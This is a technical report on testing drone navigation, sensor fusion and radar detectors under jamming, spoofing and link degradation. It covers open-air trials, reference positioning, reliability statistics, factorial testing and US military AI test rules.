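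Even matching flights with the jammer on and off might not show whether the radio or the software caused a failure. Some software runs only when a signal is lost, such as the code that switches from satellite positioning to a camera. A bug in that code would make the flight fail only under jamming, even though the remedy would be a software fix rather than a stronger radio. To find the bug, engineers would need the drone's internal logs so they could replay the same inputs through the software and see where it goes wrong.

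The improvement over the four days is just as hard to interpret. The companies may have fixed bugs between flights. The jamming may also have been weaker on later flights because the drones flew at a different height or distance from the jammer, or the improvement may have been chance. Comparing the old and new software under the same jamming would separate these possibilities, but that is hard to do in a four-day trial where drones crash.

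The public account therefore lacks the data for a degradation curve, which needs a severity and a score for each run. Albon gives no jamming levels, number of flights or miss distances. Readers can roughly rank the results from "crashed into a hill" and "closer to the target", but they can't tell how much jamming either drone could tolerate. The results are also preliminary, because Albon's account dates from July 2025, before DIU had analysed its data. The trial is still useful evidence that drones built to resist jamming can fail in the open air in ways that a test of the receiver alone would not reveal.

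Two Ukrainian companies in the same project were flying their drones in operations at home. Emeneker said one of them had already met its contract's test requirements. The other had lost its production facilities in a Russian attack and hoped to start testing within weeks. Wartime flying may be a harder test than the trial in Alaska, but nobody outside the project can compare the two without seeing the requirements and results.

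### Onboard autonomy and the radio link

Red Dragon needs no satellite signal, but it still could not find its target. The cause may have been a bug, or the loss of some other radio signal that it relied on. Its failures are a reason for caution about assuming that a drone cannot be jammed if it navigates without satellites and interprets its own camera images.

A drone demonstration in Sweden in January 2026 kept a continuous connection, so it does not show how drones behave after losing one. With a good connection, an operator or another drone can supply whatever the onboard software lacks, and an observer may not notice how much the drone depends on this help. A test of autonomy would cut the link at known moments in different phases of flight and compare the results with flights that kept the link.

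Any GNSS receiver or radar on a drone that passed such a test would still be exposed to jamming, and the drone would depend on the smaller, less capable models that GovAI describes.

### Switching GNSS off is not jamming

Many studies of navigation without satellites turn off the GNSS input in software, rather than transmitting interference, and check whether the vehicle still reaches its destination. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (Amiri, 2026) did this with Phoenix, a 0.65 kg drone that takes off vertically. The flight-control software was real, but the drone and its flight near Boulder, Colorado, were simulated.

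The navigation software used simulated inertial, magnetic, air-pressure and airspeed sensors. It started from a known position after a minute of calibration on the ground, and GNSS stayed off for the whole flight. In one early test the landing failed because the software did not detect contact with the ground. A short hover then succeeded, and a later flight along the full 2.4 km route met Amiri's criteria, which include landing within 25 m of the destination. The failed landing shows that a test without GNSS can fail for reasons largely unrelated to positioning.

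This setup tests how well the drone can navigate when its software treats satellite positioning as unavailable from the start. Jamming, by contrast, usually degrades the signal before blocking it. The earlier laboratory tests showed that a cheap receiver under moderate jamming can keep reporting positions that are metres off but marked as valid. These errors may already have entered the navigation filter by the time the receiver stops reporting positions.

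Such an error can grow long after the signal has gone. At its top planned speed of 6 m/s, Phoenix needs about 400 seconds for the route. A constant speed error of about 0.06 m/s would use up the whole 25 m in that time. If jamming makes the reported GNSS position drift by 0.5 m per second shortly before the signal fails, a filter that also estimates speed may treat the drift as real movement. If nothing corrects that error, the drone will be 200 m off after 400 seconds. A test that uses a software switch to cut off a good signal would miss this, as would a test like Amiri's, in which the drone never receives a GNSS position.

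Turning off one input also leaves every other radio signal intact. A real jammer might disturb the data link as well, or its effect might come and go as the drone turns and passes behind hills. Each time the signal returns, the software must decide whether to trust it again. In Amiri's simulation, the software doesn't have to make that decision at the start or end of an outage.

A recording of real interference is a better substitute for an open-air trial. ESA collected more than 100 terabytes of data at Jammertest in 2025 and can replay the signals to new receivers in its laboratory. The receiver then produces its own late, wrong and missing positions. Engineers can repeat the run many times, which matters because the same jamming can affect a receiver differently each time. However, the recorded signals do not change with the vehicle's movement, so a replay cannot reproduce the stronger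 jamming that a drone would meet if a false position made it turn towards the jammer.

### Finding the true position

Testers need to know a vehicle's true position to measure a position error. In ordinary road and flight tests, they usually get it from a high-grade GNSS receiver, but a trial that jams GNSS can disable that receiver along with the one under test.

The reference has to be clearly more accurate than the system being tested. If the two have independent errors, they combine as

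measured error² = system error² + reference error²

where each error is a root-mean-square average. If a system has a true error of 1 m, a reference with an error of 0.1 m makes the error look like 1.005 m, which hardly matters. A reference with an error of 1 m makes it look like 1.41 m. The errors may also be related. If the same false signal moves the vehicle's position and the reference 30 m to the east, the measured error stays small while the vehicle is in the wrong place.

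Heublein and colleagues flew a jammer on a drone around their antenna array and estimated its direction from the received signal. The estimates formed a smooth arc, as they should for a drone flying past. But the team had no precise record of the drone's path, so they could not tell how far off the estimates were. They call for synchronised position data in future flights.

The easiest way to know a car's true position, however strong the jamming, is to park it on a surveyed reference point, such as those in Jammertest's Area 2. Testers could track a moving vehicle from the ground with a laser instrument, or match its lidar scans to a map made before the trial. The lidar match works only if the system under test does not use the same lidar and map, because otherwise the two could share an error.

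Open-air trials also need a record of the true time. Spoofing can change a receiver's clock as well as its position, and a vehicle that takes its time from GNSS will then log the wrong timestamps. If the clock is 5 seconds off, a car travelling at 10 m/s appears 50 m from where it was, and some of its errors may be matched to the wrong jamming level. Jammertest's organisers therefore distribute a reference time that does not depend on the local satellite signal.

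A simulator avoids all of this because it sets the true position itself. Amiri kept that position out of the navigation software and used it only for scoring, but notes two limits. The simulator also generates the sensor data, so if its model of the wind or the magnetic field is unrealistic, the score will not show it. And Amiri did not test directly whether the true position was leaking into the navigation software, which would mean changing that position during a run and checking that the drone's decisions stay the same.

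Testers can also record a real drone's true path if they switch GNSS off only in the navigation software. The drone then carries a second GNSS receiver, whose data the software doesn't use. A competition for drones that fly without GNSS, such as the one run by Germany's innovation agency SPRIN-D, could score flights this way if there is no jamming. A real jammer makes the recording unreliable, so testers have to use surveyed points and laser tracking instead.

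A sensible trial would therefore fly each route twice. On the first flight, the jammer is off and the drone records GNSS without navigating by it, so the testers can check the laser or lidar reference against satellite positions. On the second, the jammer is on and they use that reference to measure the drone's position error. The first flight also shows how the drone performs without GNSS when nothing else is wrong, which is one of the comparisons missing from the public account of Artemis.

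## What can a degradation curve say about reliability in operation?

Operational reliability is the probability that a system completes a stated task under stated conditions. Testers can measure it by counting how often a system meets a requirement such as "The car tracks the van to within 3 m for ten minutes in city traffic, with 20 percent of messages lost." They can't do this with "The system keeps 86 percent of its clean score," because it doesn't specify a task or conditions.

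Most degradation curves plot averages, such as AP or mean position error, which do not determine how many missions succeed. Suppose the mean position error over ten drives is 2 m. All ten meet the 3 m limit if the error is 2 m on every drive, but one fails if the error is 1 m on nine drives and 11 m on the tenth. Testers can avoid this problem by scoring each run as a success or a failure and plotting the share of successes against severity.

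### Weighting by how often each severity occurs

Reliability in operation also depends on how often the system meets each severity:

reliability = Σ (share of missions at that severity × success rate at that severity)

Here is an invented system in two regions, one quiet and one with frequent jamming:

| Degradation | Success rate | Share, quiet region | Share × success | Share, jammed region | Share × success |
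|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 70% | 0.665 | 30% | 0.285 |
| Moderate | 0.80 | 20% | 0.160 | 30% | 0.240 |
| Severe | 0.20 | 10% | 0.020 | 40% | 0.080 |
| Reliability | | | 0.845 | | 0.605 |

The system and its curve are the same in both regions. For every 10% of missions that shift from no degradation to severe degradation, reliability falls by 7.5 points.

The shares are often the less certain part of this sum. With 20 test runs at each severity, the two results have standard errors of about 4 and 5 points, whereas changing the region changes the result by 24 points. Beyond a certain point, more test runs add little, and it would help more to measure how often the system encounters each level of jamming. Operators could do this by logging signal quality on ordinary journeys.

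Wide severity bands can also mislead. If success is 0.95 in the milder half of the moderate band and 0.65 in the stronger half, the average of 0.80 is inaccurate for both halves. Bands should therefore be narrow around the knee of the curve, where performance changes fastest.

### When an opponent chooses the severity

An opponent with a jammer can look for a system's weaknesses, whereas fog occurs regardless of them. The opponent therefore partly chooses the share of each degradation level. If an opponent can always impose severe degradation, the invented system's reliability is 0.20, whatever the average for the region.

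Testers should therefore report a worst case next to the weighted average. They should also state the limit they assume on what the opponent can do, because unlimited jamming power would defeat every receiver and make all systems look equally bad. Suppose an opponent has enough equipment to impose severe degradation on 40 percent of missions and moderate degradation on the rest. The worst case is then 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.56.

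A system can perform worst at a severity below the maximum. Moderate jamming of a GNSS receiver can do more harm than strong jamming, and a slow drift in position can do more harm than a large jump. Testers therefore have to search the whole range of severities for the lowest success rate, and vary how fast a false position drifts.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system's true reliability is R. The probability that it succeeds in n independent trials in a row is Rⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least R with confidence C, testers need enough successes in a row that a system with reliability R or lower would achieve them with a probability of at most 1 − C. This gives

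n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up

| Reliability to demonstrate | 80% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 32 | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 161 | 230 | 299 |

Demonstrating 90 percent reliability at 80 percent confidence takes 16 trials if none fail, or 29 if testers allow one failure. They have to set that allowance in advance, because extending the test whenever a failure occurs would reduce the confidence below the stated level.

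A short test also rejects many good systems. A system with a true reliability of 95 percent exceeds the requirement but has only a 44 percent chance of passing this test by succeeding 16 times in a row.

The count applies only to the conditions tested. A run of 299 successful flights without a jammer doesn't show how reliable the system is under jamming. Showing 90 percent reliability at 80 percent confidence separately at each of five severities takes 80 flights in total. Completing 299 flights in four days, the length of the Artemis trial in Alaska, would require about 75 a day.

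### Why frames are not trials

Frames from one flight share the same weather, route, jammer and receiver state, and a dirty camera lens would affect all of them. A ten-minute flight at ten frames per second produces 6,000 frames, so ten flights produce 60,000. Using 60,000 as n would treat the frames as independent and make almost any system look thoroughly tested.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

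effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per flight, and ρ is the correlation between results within a flight. With ρ at 0.1, the 60,000 frames give about as much information on the average success rate as 100 independent frames. With ρ at 0.5, they give about as much as 20. If every frame in a flight has the same result, they give only as much as 10, the number of flights.

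*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset with a similar structure. A radar on the Chinese coast made 71 recordings of buoys and passing ships over three days in November 2022. Each recording contains 131,072 pulses, 9.3 million in total, but lasts only about a minute. The sea changes little in a minute, so the data cover at most 71 sea conditions, and probably fewer because successive recordings were about an hour apart. Zang and colleagues trained each detector on one recording and tested it on the other 70, which is stricter than splitting the pulses at random.

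Whole flights can also be dependent on one another. Ten flights on one afternoon, past a jammer in one place, share many of the same conditions, so they support a claim about other days only if those days are similar. A software fault that appears on every flight is another shared cause, so testers should record the software version along with the date, route and jammer position.

### Faults that occur together

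A drone approaching a jammer may lose packets on its data link while its GNSS positions get worse. Jamming can also come before spoofing, so that false positions reach a tracker whose estimate is already uncertain. Separate degradation curves for packet loss, jamming and false positions do not cover these combinations.

For example, the gate of the filter that tracks the van normally rejects a false position 8 m from the prediction. After ten lost messages, the gate is wide enough to accept it, and the filter gives it 93 percent of the weight. The reported typical error then drops to about 1 m, but if the prediction was right, the estimate is now 7.4 m off.

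A factorial test finds such effects by running every combination of the faults. These are invented success rates:

| | True positions | False positions |
|---|---|---|
| No jamming beforehand | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Jamming beforehand | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Jamming alone costs 10 points and false positions alone cost 5. If the two losses simply added up, the success rate with both would be 0.80. The interaction is the difference between the actual result and that sum:

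0.30 − 0.85 − 0.90 + 0.95 = −0.50

With 20 runs per combination, the standard error of this figure is about 15 points, so an interaction of 50 points would stand out but one of 10 points would not. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 190 runs per combination, or 760 in total.

Reliability then depends on how often the faults coincide. Suppose jamming occurs on 20 percent of missions and false positions on 10 percent. If the two faults are independent, both occur on 2 percent of missions and reliability is 0.915. If false positions occur only on missions with jamming, both occur on 10 percent and reliability falls to 0.875, although each fault is as common as before. A tester who tested each fault only separately and added the losses would get 0.925 in both cases.

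Adding packet loss as a third fault gives eight combinations of "present" and "absent". In a laboratory, testers can drop packets without jamming the GNSS receiver, or jam it without dropping packets, to find out which of the two made the filter accept false positions. They should also do runs with a real or replayed jammer, which produces the combinations that occur in operation. The order of the faults matters too, because the filter applies a narrower gate to a false position that arrives before an outage than to one that arrives after it.

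Full factorial tests quickly become too large, since six faults at 11 levels each already give about 1.8 million combinations. Pairwise testing, a form of combinatorial testing, needs only 121 carefully chosen combinations to cover every pairing of levels between any two of those faults. It suits software bugs that appear whenever two conditions coincide. But with one run per pair, it cannot estimate a probability, and it can miss failures that need three particular faults at once.

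A test can also increase several faults together on a single severity scale. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (Sabet, 2026) does this for dense drone traffic, in which aircraft tell their neighbours by radio where they are and what they are about to do. From the mildest setting to the most severe, delay rises from 20 to 250 milliseconds and packet loss from 0.5 to 6 percent, and the delay also becomes more variable.

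This is realistic, but it makes it hard to tell which fault causes the failures. At 50 aircraft per square kilometre, the share of messages that missed their deadline was close to zero in the first three settings and 75.6 percent in the fourth. The deadline was 250 milliseconds, the same as the fourth setting's delay, so delay probably explains nearly all of the jump. A system with a 400-millisecond deadline might not show the jump at all.

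Traffic density reduced reception more than these settings did. At 50 aircraft per square kilometre, neighbours received 82 to 85 percent of messages, depending on the setting. At 250 aircraft, they received 31 percent in every setting. A test that varied only link quality at one traffic density would have missed the largest cause of lost messages.

### When traffic flows but tracks are lost

Sabet's study also shows how much the results depend on the measure of success. It compares three ways to keep drones apart. In the first, operators coordinate routes before take-off and apply for changes during the flight. In the second, each drone also has a controller that resolves conflicts with its neighbours without exchanging data with them by radio. The third adds the radio exchange. All three have automatic collision avoidance as a last resort.

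In one group of tests, the drones' own sensors worked only intermittently or had blocked views. Controllers that didn't share data by radio kept traffic moving, so a measure of flow alone would have shown little wrong. But at 150 aircraft per square kilometre, they lost track of other aircraft 14,636 times, compared with 201 times when neighbours shared data. Conflicts between aircraft averaged 21.33 without sharing and 1.00 with it. Sharing also reduced the flow, because the drones flew more cautiously.

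Flow was misleading when the radio link got worse, too. These are completed flights per hour at 150 aircraft per square kilometre:

| System | Good link | Severely degraded link | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordination only | 1,152 | 840 | 73% |
| Controllers with radio exchange | 853 | 507 | 59% |

Central coordination completes more flights and keeps a larger share of them when the link degrades, but it holds aircraft for well over two minutes on average. The system with radio exchange removes the holding but relies on last-resort collision avoidance, which it triggered 682 times with a good link and 717 times with a degraded one. The number of completed flights shows neither the holding time nor the use of collision avoidance. A parcel service might accept the delay, but an aircraft low on battery could not wait that long.

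Keeping traffic moving can also be dangerous when positions are false. At 200 aircraft per square kilometre with severe GNSS spoofing, the controllers without radio exchange acted quickly on position data they had no way to check. They wrongly classed the way as clear 44,551 times, compared with 16,096 under central coordination.

Besides raw flow, Sabet reports "safety-qualified throughput", which counts completed flights only from runs or periods that meet safety conditions such as no lasting conflict, no sustained loss of separation and no unresolved deadlock. This measure is much closer to mission success than raw flow. A fusion test could do the same by counting a delivery only if the drone also kept track of nearby aircraft throughout.

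The combined results still depend on the weights chosen. Sabet averages over the tested levels of disruption and weights eight kinds of scenario equally. That is a fair way to compare systems, but the average measures reliability in operation only if the eight kinds occur equally often.

The study comprises 141,944 runs and bases its confidence intervals on matched runs or scenario summaries rather than single time steps. Six aircraft carried the actual radios, but the dense traffic was simulated, so the narrow intervals for dense traffic show how consistently the simulation behaves rather than how closely it matches a real city. Sabet notes that the model of radio signals among buildings was not calibrated at a real site. The large difference in lost tracks is good evidence that flow is a poor measure of safety, but the exact counts apply to this controller and simulation.

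### How large a position error each task allows

Testers can turn a curve of position error in metres into a curve of mission success only by setting a tolerance, and tolerances differ widely. *Navigating Without GPS*, a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, compares three military uses. A loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area before striking, must be accurate to within a metre at the end of its flight. A long-range surveillance drone needs continuous position fixes over hundreds of kilometres, and a supply vehicle in a city has to stop if it loses its position. The paper gives no figure in metres for the last two.

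It also describes a simulated drone flight of 25 km under full cloud without GPS. The drone compared the terrain below with a stored map and used magnetic measurements where that failed. It obtained a fix at 41 of 44 checkpoints, or 93 percent, with a median error of 21 m. Suppose that errors to the north and to the east are independent and follow the same normal distribution. A median of 21 m then gives these results:

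| Task | Tolerance | Fixes within tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane on a local road | 0.9 m | 0.1% |
| Loitering munition at its target | 1 m | 0.2% |
| Landing near the destination, as in Amiri's simulated flight | 25 m | 63% |

The same navigation system is useless for the first two tasks and fails at the third task more than a third of the time. Readers can't work out these figures from the median alone, so testers should publish the distribution of errors, or at least the share of errors within each relevant tolerance.

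For surveillance, gaps in the fixes may matter more than the size of the error. If each checkpoint had an independent 93 percent chance of a fix, only 4 percent of flights would get a fix at all 44. But fixes probably fail in groups, for instance over flat ground with few features to match. More flights would then have no gaps, but the gaps that did occur would last longer.

The simulated flight is weak evidence about real drones because it was a single run of a browser demonstration that does not simulate spoofing, jamming or sensor noise. Its median error is also lower than expected, falling below the median of about 28 m stated for the most accurate method that produced any fixes. The Belfer Center paper describes its accuracy figures as design targets, not hardware measurements.

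### Estimating performance without labels

Once a system is in use, nobody labels its data, so its operators may not know how far performance has fallen. One simple method estimates the error rate from the detector's own confidence, so an average confidence of 95 percent gives an estimated error rate of 5 percent. Zang and colleagues show why this estimate is usually too low when conditions change. The detector can be confidently wrong, and the method compares the detector's outputs only with that same detector's decisions.

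Their alternative, probabilistic optimal transport, compares the outputs with the mix of targets and background in the training data. Suppose half the training echoes came from targets. In operation, the detector classifies eight echoes as background and two as targets, each with 95 percent confidence. Average confidence then gives an estimated error rate of 5 percent.

The new method assumes that five of the ten are targets. It pairs each output with a "target" or "background" label so that the total mismatch is as small as possible:

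- Two "target" outputs match target labels, with a mismatch of 0.05 each.
- Five "background" outputs match background labels, also at 0.05 each.
- The remaining three "background" outputs have to take target labels, at 0.95 each.

The average mismatch is 0.32, so the estimated error rate is 32 percent. If five of the echoes really are targets, the detector has missed at least three, and the true rate is at least 30 percent.

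A refined version limits the influence of extreme outputs. It uses labelled validation data to set a mismatch threshold above which an output is treated as an error, then counts how many outputs exceed that threshold in operation.

Zang and colleagues trained eight detectors and estimated the error rate of each on the 70 other recordings, which gave 560 estimates. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points. Each range of true error rates has equal weight in the average, so that the many easy recordings do not dominate.

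| Method | Target or background | Four target types and background |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.17 | 38.28 |
| Optimal transport | 3.76 | 9.51 |
| Optimal transport with threshold | 2.17 | 6.20 |

These are large improvements, particularly because the confidence method does worst when the detector is failing badly. But the new method assumes that the share of targets stays close to the share in the training data. If only two of the ten echoes in the example were targets and the detector found both, the estimate would still be 32 percent, and operators might retrain a detector that was working perfectly. The assumption is reasonable for a radar that watches the same buoys all day, but much less so for one that watches airspace, where the number of aircraft changes from hour to hour.

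The method can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose five of the ten echoes are targets, and the detector misses two of them but mistakes two other echoes for targets. It still reports five targets, so if its confidence is 95 percent on every echo, the method estimates an error rate of 5 percent when the true rate is 40 percent. Jamming that hid real targets and added a similar number of false ones could have this effect. The recordings contain changing reflections from the sea but no jamming, so the good results do not show how the method would perform under such jamming.

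A radar could still use the estimate as a warning sign, alongside measurements of jamming and comparisons with other sensors. The estimate is an error rate per echo, so converting it into a probability of mission success would require defining the task and tolerance, as with any other score.

### What official test rules require

The United States has published detailed rules for testing military AI. The main document on operational testing is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems and makes several demands that bear on degraded conditions:

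- Test plans must account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits, and must prioritise test cases for them.
- Testers must combine live trials with simulation to explore failures and degraded states safely.
- They must keep an independent test dataset that the developers never see. It must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs.
- They must define the range of operating conditions and collect evidence on performance across all of it.
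- The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system and identifying changes that call for new tests.

The manual also lists combinatorial testing among the methods testers can use. It bases the amount of testing on a risk assessment and doesn't specify levels of jamming, packet loss or position error, or a number of trials. That flexibility makes sense for a rule that covers many kinds of system, but two programmes could both comply after testing at very different severities. Readers can therefore infer little about a system's degradation curve from a statement that it "passed testing under the manual".

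The rules also exclude reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and generative AI, until test procedures for them mature. The manual concentrates on AI that learns from labelled examples, as most of the detectors in fusion studies do. It would not cover a drone that used a generative model to interpret its camera images.

A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), also covers electronic interference. It replaced a 1999 memorandum on testing electromagnetic effects. The department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) further requires that testing give sufficient confidence that autonomous weapons work as expected against opponents who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. A weighted average over fixed shares of jamming would not be enough, because an opponent who adapts will change the shares. CSIS's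 *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered this directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, so the 2023 wording may change.

The Department of Defense also offers non-binding advice on testing during development in two 2025 guidebooks, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*. The autonomous systems guidebook, which states that it is not a directive, recommends methods including adversarial testing, automated searches for the boundaries of good performance, and runtime assurance (checking a system's behaviour while it operates). It also warns that AI components whose inner workings testers cannot inspect have unknown performance in untested scenarios.

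KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, conducted the survey. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may just mean that they had looked for them. More worryingly, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey concerned a 2021 memorandum on responsible AI, not the test manual, and some projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring, a programme cannot find out whether the severities it meets in use match those assumed in its reliability estimate.
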